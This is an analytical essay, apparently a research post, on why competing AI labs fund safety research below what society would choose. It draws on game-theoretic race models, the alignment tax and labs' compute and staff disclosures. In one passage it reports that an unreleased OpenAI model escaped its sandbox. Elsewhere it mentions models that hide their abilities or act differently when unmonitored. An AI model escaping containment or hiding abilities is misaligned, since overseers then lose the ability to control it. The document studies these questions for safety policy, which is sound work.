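There is some recent evidence that customers pay extra for quality, including reliability. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. But Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak. If both figures cover the same month, Anthropic's customers paid on average nearly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else, if not more. They paid this premium after the price of AI text processing had fallen 97 percent from its level at the end of 2024.

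These developers could have chosen the cheaper models, so they evidently thought Claude was worth more. The spending figures don't show why, but a developer may pay for a model that solves harder problems, makes fewer mistakes, or already works with the company's tools. PitchBook's point about compliance is the closest to safety, since a business that answers to auditors will want a model that keeps to its rules.

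Buyers can check reliability in this sense. A bank, for example, can run a model on last year's paperwork and count the errors. But it can't check whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and most of the harm from that would fall on people who aren't customers of the bank or the lab. A market that rewards reliability can therefore do little to reduce catastrophic risks.

### The alignment tax

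Safety work that doesn't sell may also make the product worse. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a company loses by making a model safer. Researchers can measure the performance loss by testing a model before and after safety training and subtracting the second score from the first. A negative result means the training raised the score.

InstructGPT showed a tax of this kind. Its scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training data into the reinforcement learning. A year later, OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on a set of exams before training on human feedback and 74.0 percent after it, so the tax was effectively zero. But an exam average doesn't measure how well a model's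 stated confidence matches how often it is right. For GPT-4, that match was quite close before the training and much weaker afterwards.

Safety training can reduce a model's capabilities much more when the method is crude. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) tested two ways of teaching a model trained to reason at length to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's average score on maths and science tests by about 31 points. Training on examples with longer reasoning about safety lowered the score by about 7 points, but harmful answers only fell by about half. In both cases, the safety training came after the model had learned to reason. A lab that mixes safety examples in with the rest of its training may do better, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

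None of these measurements comes from a model that leads the market in late 2026. Labs don't usually release the version of a leading model from before its safety training, so outsiders can't compare its scores before and after. The clearest current statement comes from Anthropic, which warned investors, without giving a number, that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, as Yeni Şafak reports.

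Some of the tax comes as lost sales rather than lower test scores. In reply to critics, Amodei listed steps that Anthropic had taken for safety or on principle, including very strict filtering of biology questions, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these steps came at substantial cost, though some also had other motives. A strict biology filter blocks some legitimate scientists as well as people who intend harm, and those scientists may switch to a competitor.

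Enforcing the rules on how customers use a model can cost money too. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue so far in 2026 came from companies using its products in violation of its policies. On nine months' revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. OnlyCFO believes that most of these companies were using Claude's answers to train competing models. Anthropic therefore also has a commercial reason to cut them off, which makes this loss easier to accept than a loss that only protects other people.

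### Which safety work the market funds

Customers pay for safety work when they would notice if the company stopped doing it. This includes training a model to follow instructions, to indicate when it lacks the information to answer, and to refuse requests whose answers would embarrass the business using it. It also includes much of the work to stop agents from deleting files or leaking passwords, because a customer who loses a database will notice. Much of this work also improves benchmark scores, so managers may approve it without needing to call it safety research.

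Companies also have a reason to fund safeguards that let them use their own models more heavily. Rai quotes Anthropic's belief that its investments in safety techniques will let it "responsibly realise substantially more leverage from Claude" in developing new models. If a better monitor allows the company to trust its agents with more research, the monitor speeds up capability work, which gives the company a reason to allocate compute to it. The same motive gives the company less reason to fund safety work that would lead it to use its agents less.

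Commercial support is much weaker for research on rare behaviours with very large consequences. Examples include tests for models that hide their abilities, methods for telling whether a model behaves differently when it has no signs of being monitored, and safeguards for models that don't exist yet. Interpretability is in between, because its tools may eventually help with debugging or monitoring, but a project that reveals how a model represents a lie has no obvious buyer yet.

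Companies do fund some safety research, so commercial pressure isn't the only influence on their spending. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff care about AI's risks, and its legal structure gives them room to act on that concern. But when a safety team asks for chips, it has to rely on managers' convictions, while a capability team can show a benchmark score and a sales forecast. The safety team's position is even worse when its research finds a serious flaw, because the company may then have to hold back the model that was supposed to pay for the chips.

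## Why competition leaves safety research short of what society would choose

Even if a safety team could show its managers exactly how much danger each project would remove, a company that cared only about profit would put too little compute into safety. Most of the benefit would go to other people, while the company would lose some business.

Labs underinvest in safety research partly because rivals can use published findings for free. If a lab spends $50 million of compute on a way to detect when a model is lying, and publishes it, every other lab can use the method for almost nothing. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, argued that private firms do too little research for this reason. Secrecy works less well for safety methods than for products, because an accident at another lab can still hurt a company that kept its method to itself. Each lab therefore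 wants its rivals to have good safety methods but would prefer that someone else pay for them.

Companies can also learn from each other's accidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay deploying its AI to learn from its rivals' experiments. In their model, competition can make firms deploy too slowly or too fast, and a rush becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

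Rivals copy both safety and capability findings, so copying alone doesn't explain why safety gets a smaller share of compute than capability. A lab with a capability finding can sell its stronger model until rivals catch up, but it has nothing comparable to sell when it learns how to prevent a rare disaster.

A separate problem is that outsiders bear most of the harm from a serious accident. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who didn't make the decision. If a model helped someone spread a dangerous virus, most of the victims would have no connection to the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

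Finally, a firm that uses compute for safety can lose its lead. According to the same report, a lab that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful lab. The report describes similar pressure between countries, whose governments may hesitate to require safeguards if they think others won't.

These causes can operate separately. A monopolist would have no rivals to copy its findings or overtake it, but it would still have little reason to take harm to outsiders into account. A lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still worry about a competitor releasing first.

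### One more unit of safety compute

Suppose a company can move one more unit of compute from its best other use to safety research. If it maximises profit, it makes the move when

b + mℓ > c + k

Someone deciding on behalf of everyone would make the move when

b + g + mL > v

The symbols mean the following:

- b is the profit that the safety work itself brings in, for example from customers who want a reliable model.
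- g is what the work is worth to everyone else, including rivals who use the findings for free, apart from the lower risk of disaster.
- m is the amount by which the unit lowers the probability of a disaster, including one that a rival would have caused without the published findings.
- ℓ is what the company itself would lose in a disaster, and L is what everyone would lose, including the company.
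- c is the profit the unit would have earned in its other use, leaving aside any change in the company's position against rivals.
- k is the further profit the company loses because rivals get ahead of it.
- v is the value of the other use to everyone, including whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay.

The company leaves out g, the benefit to rivals who copy its research, because they don't pay for it. It counts only its own loss, ℓ, instead of society's loss, L. It also counts k, the business it would lose, which society mostly doesn't count because customers who leave one lab usually go to another. All three differences push the company towards doing less safety research than society would choose.

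But if stronger models bring the public much more than they earn for the lab, v is much larger than c, and the company undervalues capability research too. So the argument that safety is under-funded depends on mL being large enough to outweigh the gap between v and c. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely, or that more compute would do little to prevent it, can accept both rules and still think that labs spend enough on safety.

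An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two rules can be. A company considers moving $2 billion of compute to safety research, which would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Leave out b, g and k, and let c and v both equal $2 billion. Society's expected gain is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

which is five times the cost. The company can lose at most its own value, $1 trillion, so it gains

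0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

and declines. The value is invented too, though it is close to the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) announced with its Series H funding.

With these numbers, the shift is worth paying for from society's point of view if it cuts the risk by more than 0.02 points, but from the company's only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 points. Any project between those thresholds is worth doing for society but goes unfunded. If the shift also cost the company $500 million in business lost to rivals, the company's threshold would rise to 0.25 points.

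Now suppose there are three such companies, each worth $1 trillion, and each can make the same shift. Each shift protects all three companies and is worth $1 billion to each of them, so if they all make it, each spends $2 billion and gains $3 billion. But whatever the others do, a company's own shift costs it $2 billion and brings it only $1 billion. So none would make the shift on its own, even though all three would vote for a rule requiring it.

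Even a deal among the companies would leave out some projects that society wants. If each shift cut the risk by only 0.05 points, each company would get back $1.5 billion for its $2 billion, so they would vote against the rule even though society would gain $5 billion from each shift.

### How a race changes the choice

The example leaves out the race itself, in which a company's choice affects its chance of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a simple version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every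 other team, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also causes a disaster ε more often in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

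s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams it does so 80 percent of the time. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

More information can increase the danger. If each of the two teams learns its own capability but not the other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when nobody knew either team's capability. This is a problem for proposals to make labs more open about their progress, although openness may also build trust, which lowers enmity.

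These results depend on the assumption that every bit of safety is subtracted directly from a team's score and that the top score wins outright. The model includes no outsiders, and the winner suffers fully from its own disaster but still takes the risk because it doesn't want to lose. The result weakens as μ grows, since skill then matters more than cutting corners. How well the model fits AI labs therefore depends on how much a lab would gain by cutting safety. Moving a small share of compute to safety may slow a lab only slightly, but holding back a finished model for several months can lose it the lead.

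Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to a lab's actual budget. Their companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning a fixed prize. Its safety level is

s = A · Xᵅ · p^(−θ)

Here X is the compute a company puts into safety, A is how productive that compute is, and α is how strongly safety responds to more of it. The company's performance is p, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A high θ means a high "safety tax", their term for a cost much like the alignment tax. Each company avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

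Performance is proportional to the compute put into it, raised to a power β. A company that doubles its compute for both safety and performance therefore multiplies its safety level by 2^(α − θβ). If α, β and θ are all 0.5, safety rises by 19 percent. If θ is 2 instead, safety falls by 29 percent. So a company can devote a constant share of its growing compute to safety and still become more dangerous.

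This leads to the main result, which is that when the companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. A large enough subsidy for one company's compute can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to a company somewhat more careful than its rivals, because those rivals may cut back on safety to keep competing. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model at many chosen values, so the patterns are not proven. The policy advice also depends on θ, and there was far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

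*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

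When more than a certain number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep racing even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This result depends on a very large prize for being first and on firms being unable to escape the damage by dropping out. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can reduce the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. Giving every lab more chips therefore does not reliably improve safety, even though each lab would have more compute for safety research.

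### Harm to others and the fight for the lead

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each pressure contributes. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the race, before a lab accepts it. Three labs acting together would accept the delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A lab deciding for itself while racing two others would require a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from impatience for later profits, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 0.075 from the chance to win the lead.

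The fight for the lead therefore looks far more important than harm to others, but much of that difference comes from how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their compute into capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that half impatience and shared hazard don't explain. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also ranges from 39 to 91 percent, depending on which pressure one removes first. The 0.005 covers only harm that labs do to one another. The labs' payoffs leave out the public's losses, so the model can't show that those losses matter less than the race.

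Companies that care only about profit don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while the level of capability that is safe keeps rising. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. When the firms are equally capable and only a little above the safe level, both pause. When they are far above it, they race, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. Racing is still possible even if safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can advance.

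The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a different condition for pausing. Both sides pausing can be the only equilibrium if a losing lab's AI can also cause a catastrophe and catastrophe is likely enough. In both models, the firms know how great the danger is. Real labs disagree about it, and a lab that thinks the risk is small will keep going when a more worried one would stop.

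The models also differ on what one careful lab can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly when one lab holds back a lot. If it holds back a little and the prize for leading is small compared with the rest of a company's value, they may speed up. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

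### How much society should spend

Unlike these models, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should spend. It bases the estimate on the value people place on their own lives. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

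What people would pay to avoid the risk is only part of the calculation, since the spending also has to work. Jones derives the rule

x / (1 − x) = η × δ × V

where x is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. The percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent is η, the risk itself is δ, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right side is 1.8 percent.

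In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend is much larger, at 15.8 percent of GDP every year. This baseline assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, half of which money could eliminate. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was small or the spending did little good. None of these figures counts future generations. Giving modest weight to one future generation would raise the baseline amount to 29.5 percent.

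One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 16 times Anthropic's annualized spending on all compute in the first half of 2026. But Jones's figure covers anything that reduces the risk, and his model doesn't show that safety researchers could make good use of that much compute. The model also doesn't cover where a lab should find the compute, which Gan models separately.

The 8.1 percent figure is an average of the best spending level in each simulated world, but a government has to choose one amount before it knows which world it is in. The weakest input is how much risk a given amount of money removes, because Jones had no data on that and tried a wide range of values. The calculation is better evidence that a very small budget would need justification than that 8 percent is the right amount.

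Jones thinks the labs' decisions have huge effects on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the tax alone would raise the price of compute, which could make identical labs less safe if θ is low. The research it funded would have to offset any such loss of safety.

### Do markets reward safety?

One counterargument is that careful companies do better business. Customers trust them and good researchers want to work for them, which raises b in the company's rule. Courts punish careless companies, which can raise ℓ. Rivals copy careful companies, which lowers k because competitors then bear the same costs.

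Trust gives companies the strongest reason to invest in safety when the customer is the person at risk. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market θ is low or even negative, so safety and performance conflict little. A chatbot's customers aren't the likely victims of its worst misuse, and they may notice its safety measures mainly when it refuses their questions.

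Amodei's reply to critics, which Zvi reproduced, suggests that caution can lose a company customers. He wrote that competitors use their looser rules on biology questions as a selling point against Anthropic. Anthropic also delayed Mythos from February to June 2026, by which time it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead, while many other companies used the time to secure their systems. g represents this kind of benefit to others. Amodei had an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but the delay did happen, and a company looking only at the next quarter would have had little reason for it.

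Liability can work well for ordinary accidents. A lab that has to pay $10 million when its agent deletes a customer's records will spend money to prevent that. Liability works less well for the hypothetical $10 trillion disaster, because the example already assumes that the company loses everything it has. A court could order the company to pay ten times as much, but its shareholders would lose no more. The victims would also have to trace the harm to one lab's model.

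Recruitment probably helps some labs more than others. Zvi credits Anthropic with hiring people and building a safety culture that is relatively strong, though still inadequate. If skilled researchers would leave when a company cut its safety work, the company has a commercial reason to keep funding it. It is hard to say how many chips this would lead a company to give safety research. Staff can also react only to what they see, so a well-known safety team may be enough to attract them even if it has too little compute.

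### What Anthropic's policy change reveals

The claim that rivals copy good practice has had a fairly direct test. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading lab raises the industry's standard by showing that it can build AI responsibly. Anthropic tried to start one in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

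The plan partly worked. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later added bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's. The policy also pushed Anthropic's staff to build better filters, and the company found it could run that level of protection alone at a reasonable cost. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

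But on February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to meet its highest standards regardless of what other labs do. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't commit to unilaterally. The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

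This is close to what the three-company example predicts. Rivals copied safeguards that a lab could adopt alone without falling behind, while Anthropic dropped the promise that could have lost it the lead. Anthropic's list of what rivals copied doesn't include slower development, which fits Gan's view of unilateral restraint better than the more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A sceptic could answer that the old promise was never a fair test of the hopeful result, which depends on competitors believing that Anthropic would really stop. They had little reason to believe that, because the policy was voluntary and the company could rewrite it.

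The episode doesn't prove that competition forced the change. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the company was acting on a prediction. It also gave other reasons: its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in regulation, and some of the planned security measures might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. When the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change later in 2026, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company that wanted to move faster anyway would also have a reason to blame its rivals.

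The new policy still puts some pressure on Anthropic. The company has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. It also has to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The roadmap goals aren't binding, but if managers miss them, the failure will be public.

Anthropic also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. It will try to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on these commitments. They suit the three invented companies, each of which would accept the burden if it knew that the other two would as well. But to be that confident, a lab would need to know how its rivals use their chips, and labs publish very little about that.

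## How much labs spend on safety research

Anthropic appears to be the only large lab that has published a measurement of the share of its resources that goes to safety. It released the figure on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown. In the week of July 13 to 20, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. The company chose to measure compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). A lab's records can show how many chip-hours a job took, but not how much a good idea contributed.

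### What Anthropic counted as safety

Anthropic's 6 percent figure depends on what the company counted as safety work. This included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae. It excluded the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The figure therefore misses at least some of the safeguards that use compute whenever a model runs. That omission could be big, given that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

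News reports differ on how Anthropic classified work that advanced both safety and capability. Soni reports that work advancing the two equally counted as capability, while IT之家 says Anthropic excluded any work that promoted both from its safety count. A project that is mostly about safety but also makes the model slightly more capable would presumably count as safety by Soni's account, but not by IT之家's.

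A lab that wants to look responsible will be tempted to call every doubtful project safety research. Counting doubtful projects as capability research removes some of that temptation. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which offers a definition for rules that would slow AI progress. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, because they expect companies to redescribe their projects to get around a limit.

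*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that labs report how they use their chips, defines safety research more strictly than Anthropic does in Soni's description. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Suppose 100 units of research compute include 3 that help only safety, 3 that help mostly safety but also capability, 4 that help both equally and 90 that help only capability. The safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule as Soni describes it and 3 percent under Dean and Larsen's. A lab that counted everything with some safety benefit could report 10 percent.

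A strict rule would count all reinforcement learning from human feedback as capability work, so the 6 percent figure may leave out some of the training that most shapes how Claude behaves.

### What the 12 percent means

Anthropic published a second number, 12 percent, alongside the first, and news reports disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae, IT之家 and the Israeli business paper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, describe it as the safety share of research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute.

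Soni's reading is very probably right. Four outlets working in four languages reported it within about a day of the release, and they don't seem to have simply copied each other, since IT之家 and Globes both include details missing from the Reuters story. The EconoTimes version came more than five weeks later, and none of the others support it. Ghaffary's reading is compatible with Soni's except for the word "monitoring", which poorly describes a figure that leaves out safety classifiers.

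If 12 percent is the safety share of AI-led research, it also puts a limit on how much compute that research used. Let a be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-led work, and h the safety share of the rest. Then

0.12a + h(1 − a) = 0.06

AI-led work's share of the compute, a, can't be more than about one half, because safety's share of the remaining compute, h, can't be negative. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August. On Anthropic's scale, "led" means that the model does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. If AI-led work also took 26 percent of the compute in July, h is 3.9 percent, and safety's share of the compute for AI-led work was about three times its share of the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because AI-led work's share of tasks may differ from its share of compute.

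Such a gap could have mundane explanations. People presumably still run the largest training runs, which would put a lot of capability compute in the human-run group. Safety tests may also be easy to hand over to agents, since many involve running the same tasks on a new model. Neither explanation would mean that Claude prefers safety research or that automation will raise safety's overall share.

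### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent is a share of research compute only. To get a share of everything the company runs, multiply it by r, the fraction of all compute that goes to research:

safety share of all compute = 0.06 × r

Anthropic hasn't published the share of its compute spending that goes to research. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. If all of that counts as research, safety gets about 4 percent of total compute spending. But some internal use has nothing to do with AI research, and some chips were probably idle. If research's share were only 50 percent, safety would get 3 percent of the total.

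Dean and Larsen give illustrative figures for what a full disclosure might look like. In their example, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 19 percent for serving customers, and 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse, while 7 percent is idle. If all the other research is safety research, safety research would get 4/68 of research compute, or 5.9 percent. This is so close to Anthropic's figure that they may have based the example on it.

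The table shows how the safety share in this example changes with the denominator and with whether the classifiers count as safety. When the classifiers count, the denominator in the first row includes them too.

| Denominator | Safety research only | Safety research and classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Compute in use | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| All compute | 4.0% | 8.0% |

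A lab could truthfully publish any of these six numbers, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

The same problem affects comparisons with Gan's standard case, in which safety research gets 5 percent of a company's total compute and capability research gets 50 percent. Safety's share of research compute in that case is 5/55, or 9.1 percent. Anthropic's 6 percent is also a share of research compute, so it is about a third lower than the share Gan assumed.

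Even with the right denominator, a percentage doesn't show how much research a lab can do. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If 4 percent of that went to safety research, the lab spent about $220 million on it, or $17 million a week. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent about $142 million on compute for everything except serving in the first nine months of 2025. If 6 percent of that had gone to safety, it would have come to $8.5 million over nine months, half of what Anthropic would have spent in a week. At that share, small labs can't do much of the more expensive safety research, so any safety work they do probably has to rely on what larger labs publish.

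A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research in a typical week, including 6 for safety and 20 for a large training run. If the run ends and those 20 units go to serving customers, the safety share rises to 7.5 percent, even though the safety team has no more compute than before. The week Anthropic measured, July 13 to 20, may or may not have been typical, and it came before that autumn's debate about slowing down. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if labs coordinate on pacing.

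### OpenAI's shift towards safety

OpenAI announced a change of direction in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

When a lab announces that it has moved compute from training to safety, outsiders learn little about safety's total share. Suppose the lab moves 8 percent of its compute. Safety's share would grow fivefold if it had been 2 percent, but by only 40 percent if it had been 20 percent. An outsider who knows only about the shift can conclude only that safety has at least 8 percent of the lab's compute while the shift lasts.

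The duration of the shift also matters, because moving 8 percent of all compute to safety research for two weeks adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the safety share for the year. If the lab means 8 percent of its training compute, and training uses half of its chips, it has moved only 4 percent of the total. The chips may also have gone to monitoring and containment, which Anthropic's 6 percent figure at least partly excludes.

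In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term, foundational research accounts for most of the company's compute and investment. He was replying to ten current and former employees who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT, so he had a reason to define research broadly. Long-term research also isn't the same as safety research; his example was OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher, which would presumably speed up capability work a great deal.

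OpenAI could probably calculate its safety share. According to the same article, its researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", so the company must have some record of who requested and received compute. Several people close to OpenAI said that researchers who weren't working on language models often had their requests turned down or got too little compute to test their ideas. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the company had also declined requests from its superalignment team, which it set up to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, despite promising the team 20 percent of its compute. Pledges are therefore not reliable evidence of how much compute a team used.

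### Counting publications

Labs disclose little about their compute, so outsiders have tried to estimate their priorities from what they publish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* reports a "very robust downwards trend" in the safety share of Anthropic's published research. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023, and that people judging by recent publications alone might no longer rank it ahead of other labs.

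This may reflect Anthropic's publicity more than its research. The post itself suggests that the safety share of the work may not have changed, and that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may have become more vocal. A company with many more products has more to announce, and each product announcement lowers the safety share of its output even if the safety team publishes as much as before.

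Publication counts can also overstate safety's share of a lab's research. Labs have commercial reasons to keep their best capability methods secret, while publishing safety findings helps other labs avoid accidents and improves the company's image. If a lab finishes 100 projects, 10 of them about safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 10 percent of its research but 40 percent of its publications. Safety's share of publications at any one time is therefore close to useless for estimating its share of compute. The trend is somewhat more informative, but only if the lab's approach to choosing what to publish has stayed about the same, which seems unlikely for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

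Publication counts also treat a paper that needed a few hours of inference the same as one that needed a month on thousands of chips. An interpretability team might publish ten short studies of a small model while using less compute than one attempt to map a large model. If the lab then gave the team enough chips for the large project, the team's publication count could easily fall.

### Counting people

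Staff numbers are harder to distort with publicity, but they depend on who is counted as working on safety. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on issues related to AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. This was one former employee's count of a narrowly defined group. It probably excluded people who filtered harmful requests or tested products, many of whom the company might have counted as safety staff.

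Counting safety staff became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes this as part of a long series of departures and disbanded safety teams. One argument for such a merger is that safety researchers who work next to the people training a model may be able to influence it earlier. But without a separate safety department, outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart whether the number of safety staff has risen or fallen.

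In late November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams.

Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so a hundred people would have been about 4 percent of its staff. Headcount had more than doubled in the months before then, so the percentage was probably considerably lower by November 2026. The hundred would be a larger share of the people who build models. Anthropic also didn't say how many people it was adding them to, so the announcement has the same weakness as a shift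 in compute.

Anthropic still gave up people from the pre-training and reinforcement learning teams, whom it needed to build its next model, and delayed that model by at least six weeks. The move is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than hiring 100 new people would have been, because a growing company can hire for safety without taking anyone away from capability work.

But many of them may not do the kind of safety research that the 6 percent figure measures. Amodei's announcement also covered highly restricted computing clusters, more than 18,000 security issues the company had found and fixed, and a plan to replace outside software with its own. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave well.

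Moving researchers to safety work doesn't necessarily move compute with them. Suppose safety has 20 percent of a lab's researchers and 6 percent of its research compute. Then each capability researcher has, on average, about four times as much compute as each safety researcher. If 100 people leave pre-training for security work and their former colleagues keep the chips, the safety share of staff rises but the safety share of compute doesn't change. Researchers who switch to large alignment experiments would need a lot of compute to be useful, and Anthropic has not published a newer compute figure that would show whether they got it. IT之家 relays the company's point that a compute share doesn't represent its whole safety effort, which is fair and also applies to a staff count.

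### What the other labs disclose

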